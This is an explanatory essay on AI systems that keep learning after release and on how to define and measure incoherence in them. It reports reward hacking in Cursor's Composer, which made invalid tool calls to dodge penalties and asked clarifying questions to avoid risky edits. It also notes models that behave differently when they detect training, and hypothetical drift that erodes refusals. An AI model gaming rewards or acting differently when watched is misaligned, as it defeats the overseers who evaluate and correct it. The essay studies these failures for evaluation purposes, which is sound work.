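# Incoherence in AI systems that keep learning after deployment: what it means and how to measure it

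## How AI systems go on learning after release

Continual learning is learning that happens after an AI system's release and changes how the system later behaves. Commercial chatbots did little of it for most of their history. A developer trained a model, tested it, released it and replaced it some months later. Some products now keep learning after release. As of late 2026, ChatGPT keeps notes on its users and revises them in the background, and the maker of one programming tool has reported retraining its model on customers' reactions as often as every five hours.

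Each of these changes is based on a small part of the system's experience, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will fit with the rest of what the system does. A system can come to apply conflicting rules to equivalent requests, or reverse itself in a way its earlier predictions gave no reason to expect. Such faults are called incoherence. Measuring it first requires knowing what changes in these systems, how often, and who decides.

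### Weights, memories and dispositions

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. The weights start as random numbers, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training gradually adjusts them until the network gives useful outputs.

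In a single training step the model produces some outputs, a formula scores them, and an algorithm works out for each weight whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would raise the score. It then moves every weight a little in the better direction:

θ(new) = θ(old) + η ∇J(θ(old))

Here θ is all the weights, J is the score, ∇J is the list of slopes (how fast the score rises as each weight increases), and η is a small number that sets the step size. The score is the formula's only measure of the model's behavior. A step computed from reactions to computer code changes the same weights that produce the model's medical advice and refusals. Any resulting change in that advice or those refusals is a side effect unless the developer has included them in the score.

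A stored memory is text or other data that the system saves outside the model's weights, looks up later and gives to the model along with the user's message. Claude's memory, according to Transformer, keeps information from past chats in a separate database that the model can consult much like an attached file. Editing a memory doesn't change the weights, but it may change the next answer as much as changing the weights would.

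An update is one change to the system's weights or stored memory in response to experience. A version is the system between two updates; if the updates change the weights, engineers call it a checkpoint. Evaluators compare later versions with a reference version, usually the one they tested before release.

Language models draw each reply at random from a range of possible replies, so a single reply is weak evidence of what a version is like. A disposition is what the system tends to do in a kind of situation, expressed as a probability over its responses. If a version would refuse a certain request 97 times in 100, its disposition includes both the 97% chance of refusing and the 3% chance of not refusing. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) uses *z* for the system's internal state, which includes weights, memories and the conversation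 so far, and *p*( · | *z*, *x*) for the probabilities of its possible outputs to an input *x*. After each turn, an update rule revises *z* based on the input, the output and any feedback. In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the probabilities depend only on *x*, for every user at any time. If the system learns, the same question can have different output probabilities in March and in June, or for two users in the same office, because *z* can differ.

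### Three levels of learning in use

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify continual learning by where the system holds what it has learned. In in-context learning, information accumulates in the context window, the text the model can process at once, and affects later replies until the session ends and the system discards it. Storage-based learning keeps the weights fixed but adds an external store that the system can write to and read from in later sessions. Examples include chatbot memories and the instruction files that some AI agents keep for themselves. Parameter-based learning changes the weights, or how the parts of an agent fit together, in response to what happens during deployment.

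One product can combine all three. In-context learning naturally stays with the individual user, but a developer can run the other two either separately for each user or centrally, with one shared system learning from everyone's experience. When learning is separate, copies that were identical at release become different over time.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which covers only changes to a model's weights and excludes memory and document retrieval. It does so for a practical reason, because an operator can delete a harmful document but nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. Fazl Barez wrote that essay and also co-wrote the paper with the three levels, so the definitions probably differ because they serve different purposes.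 The wider definition is better for studying incoherence, since contradictory answers are just as bad for a user when they come from an outdated note as when they come from changed weights. Even under the wider definition, a conversation that leaves nothing behind in memory or weights does not create a new version of the system.

Pacchiardi and colleagues deliberately exclude one-off retraining started by a user and new versions released by a provider from the three levels, because neither involves a system adapting to experience continuously and on its own. This distinction is clear in principle, but the best-documented commercial case is very close to the boundary.

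### Cursor's training loop

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Composer is the model its maker built for that agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), published by the company in March 2026, describes how it trains Composer on live use. The description and all the figures are the company's own. In reinforcement learning (RL), each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely.

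Developers normally train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and training on real sessions removes the need to simulate either. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano gives another reason to distrust simulation, which is that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then behaves differently in training than in production.

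Software in the editor records how people respond to what Composer has done. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from sessions with the current checkpoint and converts users' reactions into rewards. The post names the model's edits as one source of reward but does not list every signal. The outcomes it reports suggest that Cursor also tracks signals such as whether the agent's code stays in the project and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. Most feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor then updates all the model's weights and checks the new checkpoint for significant regressions with a set of tests that includes its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting reactions to it.

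The company does all this in about five hours to keep the data "on-policy", or nearly so, meaning that the model being trained is the same one that produced the behaviour users reacted to. Older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data the signal is noisy, so the company needs large batches to see progress.

Cursor checked whether the loop improved the product by running A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the outcomes. For Composer 1.5, it reports that agent edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes, margins of error or baseline rates. The edit and follow-up measures also closely resemble the reactions the company trains on. Gains in them are decent evidence that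 the loop improves what it is meant to improve, but much weaker evidence about the model's other behavior.

The post gives more detail about what went wrong. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In one, Composer often had to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first threw out examples in which the call was invalid. If success scored +1 and failure −1, to use made-up numbers, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success would have an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while an invalid call would be thrown out and carry no penalty. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

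The behavior in the other case looked more polite. Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Some clarifying questions are welcome, but nothing in the reward would ever have reversed the incentive, and without intervention the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring caught the problem, and the company then changed the reward.

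They argue that reward hacking is harder to sustain with live users than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, and each complaint serves as a bug report. They say this depends on the reward truly capturing what users want. In both of their cases it did not, and staff had to notice the problem and step in.

The loop resembles learning that runs by itself in that it is continuous and driven by live experience. But each checkpoint passes a test before release, the weights don't change between releases, and people rewrite the reward when it goes wrong. The loop still differs clearly from Cursor's ordinary releases, such as Composer 2.5, a numbered product that Cursor built on the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. For measurement, the number of versions matters more than whether the loop counts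 as learning that runs by itself. One checkpoint every five hours, the fastest pace the company claims, would produce about 33 versions in a week.

### Which systems learn at which level in late 2026

In-context learning is everywhere, in every chatbot and agent that takes account of what the user said earlier in the conversation.

Storage-based learning reached a mass audience with ChatGPT. In June 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a new memory system, which it calls "dreaming." *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the system can revise memories over time to keep them relevant. Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion* traces the rollout from paying users in the United States to more countries and price plans, and cites OpenAI's figure of about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users at the end of September. Not all of these users have memory, and those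 who do can switch it off.

The system selects what to remember, and it can select badly. Heute's *So findest du heraus, was ChatGPT über dich weiß* describes a person whom ChatGPT remembers as a keen handyman after they look up repair instructions for a week, and a traveller who it assumes lives at their holiday destination. Corrections can also be incomplete, because deleting a conversation does not delete a memory that came from it, according to Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages.

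The same help pages describe separate settings for memory and training. One controls what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and the other controls whether OpenAI may use the conversations to improve its models. If the user allows this, the conversations may help shape a later model, which OpenAI releases when it chooses. Developers still release new models periodically in this way, though the intervals are short. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, a November issue of his weekly newsletter, lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, two GPT-6.2 models from OpenAI and two more models from Google.

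Few deployed AI systems learn by updating their parameters. Cursor's loop is the clearest example, but the account of it dates from March. SpaceX bought the company in August and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. The account therefore shows that such a loop has run in a commercial product, but not that it still does. A start-up called Trajectory sells a similar platform, which retrains open-source models on feedback from a customer's own application. UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round* lists the legal AI company Harvey and the financial AI company Rogo among its users. People stay involved in the training, which one of the founders presents as a safety advantage.

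Models that change their own weights are still experimental. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them and raised its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to as high as 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

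### Why this unsettles safety evaluation

When a government institute tests a model *M* for dangerous capabilities, it gets *M* from the developer and writes a report on the results, and the developer then releases *M*. The report is useful because people use the same model that the institute tested. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the problem, once the system learns in service, people use changed versions, *M*′ and then *M*″, and the report describes a model that is no longer in use.

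Several other safeguards also depend on the system staying the same after release. A model card, which sets out a model's abilities and limits, describes one version. Developers also use the released checkpoint to calibrate the monitors that scan a system's outputs or written reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect such monitors to raise false alarms over things the system has since learned to handle, and to miss new faults. The researcher Stephanie Chan extends the point to alignment training, the reinforcement learning that gives a model its desired behaviour before release, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 CoLLAS conference keynote that she later updated. She argues that this training is so large and expensive that developers cannot repeat it.

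Developers can test a model again after every update, and Cursor runs tests in each cycle. CursorBench measures software engineering, however, so a good score is no evidence that a model still refuses to write malware. Thorough safety testing is far more expensive, and Chan thinks it is too expensive to run continually with current methods. She adds that a model given the same tests repeatedly may adapt to them, especially if its behaviour during testing feeds back into its training. Personal versions would multiply the work. In one of her hypothetical scenarios, half the world's adults have an assistant that learns continually about its owner. Pacchiardi and colleagues also think testing after every step would be ideal but is infeasible for systems that adapt often and to each user, and they propose evaluating whole trajectories of behaviour instead.

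The urgency depends on the level at which a system learns. The Oxford essay judged in January 2026 that continual learning at scale, meaning learning that changes a model's weights, was still far off for the most advanced models. Storage-based learning is already widely used. However, the evidence of harm comes mostly from long conversations and one-off retraining. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the same failures plausible for stored memories and for weights that change during deployment, and the evidence supports little more than that.

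Learning from ordinary users can change a system's behaviour without any attacker being involved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant whose users sometimes object to a refusal, often with good reason. If the assistant learns from what satisfies them, it refuses a little less after each round, and over thousands of conversations it gradually stops making the refusals that evaluators recorded. In a simpler hypothetical case, a shop releases a refund assistant that has passed its tests, then lets it learn from customer ratings. Customers rate a granted refund more highly than a correct refusal, so the updates make the assistant more likely to grant refunds, regardless of the shop's written policy.

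## Choosing what will count as incoherence

A refund assistant that grants more refunds after every round of customer ratings shows drift, a change in a system's dispositions over successive versions. The shop may object, but if the assistant has grown more generous to all customers at the same rate, its dispositions still fit together, and a test for incoherence should not flag it. Whoever writes the test must first decide what it should detect. People use "incoherence" for at least four different faults, and a system can have one without the others.

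### Four faults under one name

The assistant, its shop's rules and every number about it below are invented. The shop's written policy allows refunds for 30 days after purchase.

Scatter is the variation in a single version's responses when it gets the same test item repeatedly. A test item is a fixed prompt or task that an evaluator gives to every version. Suppose the item is a request to refund a kettle bought 40 days ago. The evaluator sends it 100 times, each time in a new session, and the assistant refuses 80 times and grants the refund 20 times. The chance that two replies disagree is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so two customers with identical requests would get different answers about a third of the time, purely by chance.

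A contradiction is two or more dispositions of one version that no single consistent set of beliefs, preferences or rules allows. Suppose a version refuses the kettle request 99 times in 100 when the customer asks for "a refund" and grants it 99 times in 100 when the customer asks for "my money back". It has hardly any scatter, but no refund rule fits both answers. An evaluator has to compare the answers to the two wordings to find the contradiction, because repeating either one alone would not reveal it. Making the version always give its most probable reply, which is the usual way to remove scatter, would make it contradict itself every time.

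Updating incoherence is a gap between what a system now predicts and the average of what it expects to predict after its next update. A system without it satisfies

p_now(A) = E_now[ p_next(A) ]

p_now(A) is the system's present probability for a claim A, and p_next(A) is the probability it will give A after the update. E_now is the average over the update's possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the system now gives each one. Suppose the assistant gives 60% to the claim that a typical late customer has a genuine fault to report. It also gives equal chances to tonight's update leaving that figure at 60% or raising it to 80%. The average is 70%, ten points above its present prediction. If the update will bring real evidence, the assistant should already have moved to 70%. Otherwise, the update is changing the prediction for some other reason. A large change isn't a violation in itself.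 A jump to 90% would be fine if the assistant had given a fall to 30% the same probability.

Internal mismatch is conflict between parts of the system. The weights may encode the 30-day rule while a note in stored memory gives 45 days, so the kettle's owner gets a refund only when the system happens to look up the note. A model's internal activity can also conflict with its output. A readout, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the model's internal activations, might indicate that the model represents a claim as fraudulent while its reply describes the claim as valid. The system's answers can stay consistent for months despite such a mismatch, then contradict each other when someone changes how the lookup works.

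### Errors and changes that are not incoherence

All four faults concern how a system's dispositions and parts fit together, so a system can be coherent and wrong. If the assistant wrongly treats the return period as 60 days, quotes 60 days to everyone and gives refunds accordingly, none of the four measures will detect the error. Only a comparison with the written policy will. A misaligned system, which pursues something other than what its owner wants, can also be coherent. For example, an assistant that grants every request because generosity earns good ratings follows one simple rule. A developer can therefore remove incoherence by making a system worse, and an evaluator who looked only at a coherence score would record that as progress.

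Coherence tests are still useful because they work without an answer key. When two of a system's factual claims contradict each other, the evaluator knows that at least one is false, even without knowing which.

Forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability or behaviour through later learning. If months of English-language chats leave the assistant unable to handle requests in Polish, its remaining dispositions may still agree with one another. But if the forgetting is partial, and the 30-day rule survives in English but not in Polish, the same request gets different answers in the two languages and the version contradicts itself.

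Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by its behavioural profile, which combines capabilities (what it can do) with propensities (what it tends to do), and list ways learning can make that profile worse. Most of their examples involve drift or forgetting. In one, a developer rewarded a model for a "Nerdy" personality, and the model became more inclined to mention goblins. This effect was unwanted and spread beyond its target, but a model can mention goblins in every context without contradicting itself.

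Some changes in the assistant's answers are correct. If the shop extends its return period to 45 days on 1 June, the May version should refuse the kettle request and the June version should grant it, so answers should count as contradictory only if they come from the same version. Differences between customers can also be legitimate. If members of the shop's loyalty scheme get 60 days, the assistant should treat them differently. Almost any two requests differ in some way, so the evaluator needs to take the list of relevant differences from the shop's policy and settle it before seeing the answers.

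### Standards for judging a contradiction

Logical consistency is the oldest standard. A set of statements is consistent if all of them could be true together. Checking the statements in pairs can miss a conflict. For example, "every item with a receipt qualifies for a refund", "this kettle has a receipt" and "this kettle does not qualify" cannot all be true, though any two of them could be true together.

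Logical consistency is too strict a standard for a system with degrees of confidence. The assistant might be 95% sure that each of 100 decisions is right and also quite sure that at least one is wrong. These 101 claims cannot all be true, but it is consistent to hold each with that degree of confidence. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 decisions are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after the author who stands by every sentence of a book but apologises in the preface for its errors.

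The usual standard for degrees of confidence is the probability axioms. No probability is negative, a certain truth has probability 1, and the probabilities of alternatives that exclude one another add up. The standard argument for obeying them is the Dutch book, a set of bets that someone would accept at their own odds but that together guarantee a loss. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the example of a person who puts 60% on heads and 70% on tails. In exchange for one apple, someone offers this person 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. The person values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept, and they lose 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands.

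The same method catches less obvious faults. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to the kettle coming back, 0.7 to its being intact if it comes back, and 0.2 to its coming back intact. The first two figures imply 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for the third. Yudkowsky uses these same numbers to work out a set of bets that the assistant loses whatever happens, with tickets that pay $1 each. The bettor sells the assistant ten tickets on the first claim for $6 and ten on the second for $7, refunding the $7 if the kettle never comes back. The bettor also buys ten tickets on the third claim from the assistant for $2. If the kettle stays away, the bettor gains 6 − 2 = $4. If it comes back damaged, the bettor gains 6 − 10 + 7 − 2 = $1. If it comes back intact, the bettor gains 6 − 10 + 7 − 10 − 2 + 10 = $1.

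It's less clear which number to test in a language model. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that a model can express 80% confidence in two ways. When asked for Beyoncé's last album, it can give a probability of 0.8 to the words "Cowboy Carter", or a probability of 1 to a sentence saying it is 80% sure the album is *Cowboy Carter*. They warn that simply choosing one of these doesn't solve the problem, since nobody knows which one a given model uses. It is safer to test both and report the results separately.

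Preferences have their own standard, called transitivity, which says that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. Yudkowsky's example is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny for pineapple instead, then accepts a free swap to onion and another to mushroom. This is called a money pump, because the diner ends up with the original slice and a penny less. The refund assistant would be open to one if it preferred replacing a kettle to repairing it, refunding to replacing, and repairing to refunding. If every change of plan cost the shop £2, a persistent customer could get the assistant to make all three changes and return to its original plan, at a cost to the shop of £6.

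Many of an assistant's dispositions, such as when it refuses and how hard it checks a story, are neither beliefs nor rankings. For these the evaluator can borrow a principle from law and ethics, like treatment of like cases. If requests x and x′ match in every feature that the rule makes relevant, then

| p(grant | x) − p(grant | x′) | ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference that the evaluator will tolerate. The assistant that answers "a refund" and "my money back" differently fails by 0.98. Everything depends on the list of relevant features, and the mathematics does nothing to supply it.

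### The AGM theory of belief revision

A system that learns also needs a way to take in information that conflicts with what it already holds. The classical theory of how to do this is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences K that includes all their logical consequences, and it places conditions on K∗A, the set that results when the agent revises K to accept a new sentence A. The main ones are:

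- **Acceptance:** A belongs to K∗A.
- **Consistency:** K∗A contains no contradiction, unless A is itself contradictory.
- **Minimal change:** the agent gives up no more than it has to. If A conflicts with nothing in K, the agent simply adds it and draws the consequences.

To revise K by A, the agent first removes enough from K that it no longer implies not-A, and then adds A. Suppose the assistant believes that nobody gets a refund without a receipt, that Ms Okafor has no receipt, and that the shop never refunds opened software. The manager then tells it that Ms Okafor will get a refund. The first two beliefs together rule this out, so the assistant must give up at least one of them. Minimal change requires keeping the software rule, which plays no part in the conflict, but it doesn't determine whether the assistant should conclude that the receipt rule has an exception or that Ms Okafor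 has found her receipt. To decide that, the assistant needs a ranking of how firmly it holds each belief.

Hase and colleagues recount that philosophers have proposed many such rankings and agreed on none. Their example is learning from a reliable source that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and consistency alone does not determine which to believe. An evaluator also can't always tell a bad revision from a good one by its result. What an agent should conclude from new evidence depends on its background beliefs, so an odd answer after an update may be a sensible inference from unusual prior beliefs.

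AGM also has two limits that matter for deployed systems. It deals only in full belief, so Hase and colleagues take Bayesian theory, which handles degrees of belief, as their gold standard. It also requires the agent to accept all new information. A refund assistant, for example, should not accept every customer's account of the shop's policy, and Hase and colleagues note that evaluations of edited models do not separate updates a model should accept from those it should resist. Even so, AGM is useful for showing how little an ordinary training step guarantees. A step that raises a score does not check for consistency, ensure that the model fully adopts the new information, or protect unrelated beliefs. In their own experiment, Hase and colleagues found that edits to language models generalised poorly to related facts.

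### Does exploitability show irrationality?

Dutch books and money pumps are persuasive because the agent is certain to lose money and gets nothing in return, which is hard to defend as a matter of taste. Yudkowsky extends this argument to dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. His character Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than if she had made no trades. No fixed exchange rate would justify all three trades. Yudkowsky argues that an agent which avoids all dominated strategies will look from outside like an expected utility maximiser, which gives each outcome a number (its utility) and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted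 average.

Yudkowsky calls his demonstrations intuitive arguments rather than proofs, and he accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He also discusses the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning halved, so no way of assigning utilities to the sums of money fits both choices. Yudkowsky describes how to charge such a person a penny to switch gambles before a coin toss and another penny to switch back after it. The person might reply that they value the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky grants that such feelings can matter and do not fit the theory, but he thinks a minute of comfort is a poor reason to give up a chance at so much more money. Whether the person's choices count as incoherent therefore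 depends on whether the feeling is treated as part of the outcome.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pushes this dependence to its limit. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, defines a utility function over complete histories:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Every system maximises its own U, whatever it does, including the refund assistant that pays when a customer asks for "my money back" and refuses when one asks for "a refund". Shah was arguing against the inference that an intelligent AI will pursue goals in a dangerous way, but his construction is also a problem for measuring incoherence, because every possible record of behaviour counts as coherent. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives an everyday example. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays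 to fly home looks like the victim of a money pump, unless they wanted a trip to Paris.

Some critics accept the construction but deny that it matters much. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Training may be that connection, because a process that scores a system on outcomes will penalise going round in circles and will hardly ever produce a system that values circling for its own sake. I find this persuasive only for behaviour that the score covers.

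 Customers rate single conversations, so their ratings put no penalty on a circle that runs through several of them.

An evaluator can solve this problem by deciding in advance which outcomes count as the same. If the shop stipulates that a refund is the same outcome whatever words the customer used, Shah's utility function is ruled out and the assistant's two answers conflict. A vendor's claim that its system is coherent is meaningless until the vendor says which outcomes it treats as the same.

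In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) reviews the theorems that writers on AI safety cite and finds none proving that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk a dominated strategy. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, and does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve a sure loss, but they constrain only degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are transitive and complete.

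Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent may instead have a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. An agent with such gaps can avoid exploitation by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Without this policy, it might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and lose the dollar. Thornley shows that an agent never has to act against its preferences to follow this policy if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them.

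*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) instead defends completeness, transitivity and independence (the axiom that the Allais choices break) as requirements of rationality. Thornley replies that the money pump for completeness never forces the agent into the losing choices, and that Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness. They are partly arguing about different claims, since Gustafsson is writing about what rationality requires, while Thornley is mainly disputing a prediction about what advanced AI will be like.

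A test that forces a choice between two remedies may confuse a gap in preferences with a contradiction. Suppose the assistant picks a £10 voucher over a repair about half the time. The evaluator should repeat the test with an £11 voucher. If the assistant still picks the voucher about half the time, that suggests a gap, though random variation could look much the same. Only a cycle of reliable choices should count as a violation. Thornley's protective policy also needs a record of what the agent has turned down, and an assistant that forgets each session when it ends has no such record. Evaluators should therefore treat exploitability as evidence of the losses a fault could cause, but not as proof of irrationality by itself. A contradiction that nobody exploits can still be unfair to customers.

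### Must a system agree with its past self?

In his 2015 paper *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that rationality makes no demands across time. On his view, what a person ought to believe depends only on their state at that moment, and their own past and future opinions have no more authority over them than other people's. One of his reasons comes from thought experiments in which one person divides into two. If rationality required agreement with one's earlier self, it would depend on who counts as the same person, and in these cases that question may have no clear answer. Another is that people forget, and someone who has lost a piece of evidence cannot be at fault for failing to use it.

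One objection is that a person who switched opinions every minute without new evidence would seem irrational, even if their opinions were consistent at each moment. Hedden responds by relying on the view that a body of evidence supports only one state of opinion. Two time-slices with the same evidence should then agree, even without a rule requiring consistency over time. This response will not satisfy people who think the same evidence often allows several reasonable opinions.

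Division is routine for software. A developer can release a thousand copies of an assistant that then learn from different customers, and it would be strange to call each copy irrational for disagreeing with the others. Hedden's view fits the decision to treat drift separately from contradiction, but drift can still cause harm. If Monday's version promises a customer a refund and Tuesday's version refuses it, the customer has a grievance whether or not the change counts as irrational.

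Updating incoherence is harder to interpret. It is a gap between a system's present prediction and its present expectation of a later one, so avoiding it doesn't require the system to stick to past predictions. But on Hedden's view, a system should defer to its next version, as to any expert, only if it has reason to think that version is better informed. A gap therefore has two possible explanations. The present prediction may neglect evidence that the system expects to receive, or the update may not be a response to evidence at all. Updates driven by customer ratings that reward generosity would be an example of the second. Dutch books that run across several updates raise the same issue.

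### One set of beliefs or many characters

All these standards assume a single believer or chooser, but language models learn from text by millions of people who disagree. Hase and colleagues describe a view on which a model simulates agents and has no beliefs of its own. Only the characters it imitates in a given context have beliefs. On this view, a model that affirms a claim in the voice of a doctor and denies it in the voice of a conspiracy theorist is working correctly. They also describe a view on which a model is more like a database. A database does not aim to be consistent, so any conflict in it is the fault of the people who built it.

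The reply to both is that after a model learns to imitate text, developers train it further on human judgements, which pushes it towards truthful claims that don't contradict one another. Some philosophers, including Hofweber, argue that this is enough for the model to have beliefs of its own. Hase and colleagues leave the matter open, because nobody knows how far this training reshapes a model. They add that models remain much less coherent than people. When an edited model gives conflicting answers, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to keep its beliefs consistent, or its continued imitation of authors who disagree, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

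An evaluator can make much progress without settling this question. The shop has released one character, its refund assistant, and customers deal only with that character. The evaluator can keep the assistant's defining instructions fixed and look for contradictions in its behavior. Suppose it applies one return period to polite customers and another to angry ones. The simulator view may explain why, since the tone of a message can call up a different character, but the difference should still count as incoherence because the customers were treated unequally. A conflict between the refund assistant and a pirate that someone has asked the same model to play should not count.

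### From the worry to the measurement

The last two rows of the table list worries that no measure of coherence will catch.

| Worry about the invented refund assistant | What to measure | What would count as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical requests get different answers by luck | Scatter | Replies to one repeated item disagree more often than a limit set beforehand |
| Customers get refunds by changing their wording | Contradiction, judged by like treatment of like cases | The chance of a refund differs by more than ε between requests that match in every relevant feature |
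| The rules it states cannot all hold | Contradiction, judged by logic | A set of its firm statements that could not all be true together |
| Its estimates do not fit together | Contradiction, judged by the probability axioms | Probabilities that allow a Dutch book, such as exhaustive alternatives that sum to 1.2 |
| It can be led in circles between remedies | Contradiction, judged by transitivity | A circle of reliable choices among outcomes fixed beforehand; gaps do not count |
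| Ratings push its predictions in a direction it can foresee | Updating incoherence | Its present prediction differs from the average it expects after the next update |
| Its memory and weights hold different rules, or its words differ from its internal state | Internal mismatch | Two parts support incompatible answers to the same item, even if its replies look consistent |
| It becomes more lenient month by month | Drift, not incoherence | The chance of a refund departs from the reference version with no change in policy to justify it |
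| It applies the wrong return period to everyone | Error, not incoherence | Its answers differ from the written policy |

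## How a series of updates produces contradictory dispositions

A version can contradict itself even when every update did what its designers wanted. An update fits the network to a few examples, and its effect on other requests depends on how similar the network's representations of those requests are to its representations of the examples. This similarity is only loosely related to whether the same rule covers two requests or whether one fact implies another. Some updates therefore fail to change responses they should change, and others change responses to unrelated requests. Researchers have produced both failures in the laboratory. The best-documented case in released products is a habit of mentioning goblins that spread through several of OpenAI's models.

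### A correction that reaches only one tone of voice

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose the hypothetical refund assistant describes each request with two numbers. The first is 1 if the purchase is outside the 30-day return period and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the customer writes formally and −1 if casually. The assistant multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a refusal score. It refuses if the score is above zero and grants the refund otherwise. Real models have billions of weights and learn their own features, but a small training step works in much the same way in them.

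The weights start at (2, 0), so tone doesn't affect the score. A late formal request, (1, 1), scores 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. A late casual request, (1, −1), also scores 2, and the assistant refuses both. Then a casual customer complains, and an update has to lower the casual request's score from 2 to −1. Many pairs of weights would give that score. Training on the complaint alone moves the weights along the direction of the input, so it ends at the pair closest to (2, 0). The score has to fall by 3 and the input's squared length is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so the weights change by −3/2 × (1, −1) = (−1.5, 1.5). The new weights are (0.5, 1.5).

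The casual request now scores 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, as intended, and the formal request still scores 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. An evaluator who checks whether the assistant has forgotten how to handle the formal request will find no change. But the assistant now refuses or grants the same late refund depending on the customer's tone, which is irrelevant under the shop's policy.

The formal score stayed still because the two requests have no overlap. To find the overlap of two inputs, multiply their matching numbers and add the results, which here gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. In a linear system like this one, an update on input x changes the score of any other input x′ by

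change at x′ = change at x × (x · x′) / (x · x)

where the dot stands for overlap. A formal request inside the return period, (0, 1), has an overlap of −1 with the complaint, so its score changes by −3 × (−1)/2 = +1.5. It used to score 0, and now the assistant refuses a refund that the policy allows. After a single complaint, tone decides every case.

A consistent update, to weights of (−1, 0), was available. It would grant every late refund regardless of tone, which might be bad for the shop but would treat like cases alike. That update has a length of 3, whereas the one that makes an exception for casual writing has a length of about 2.12. AGM's principle of minimal change applies to beliefs, but this kind of training minimises the change in the weights, whether or not the resulting rule is consistent.

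### The order of the lessons

When requests do overlap, a later update can undo an earlier one. Suppose another version starts with both weights at zero. It must learn to refuse request a = (1, 0), with a target score of 1, and to grant request b = (0.6, 0.8), with a target score of −1. Their overlap is 0.6.

If the version learns a before b, its weights become (1, 0) and b scores 0.6. To lower b's score to −1, the next update subtracts 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the weights, which also lowers a's score by 0.96.

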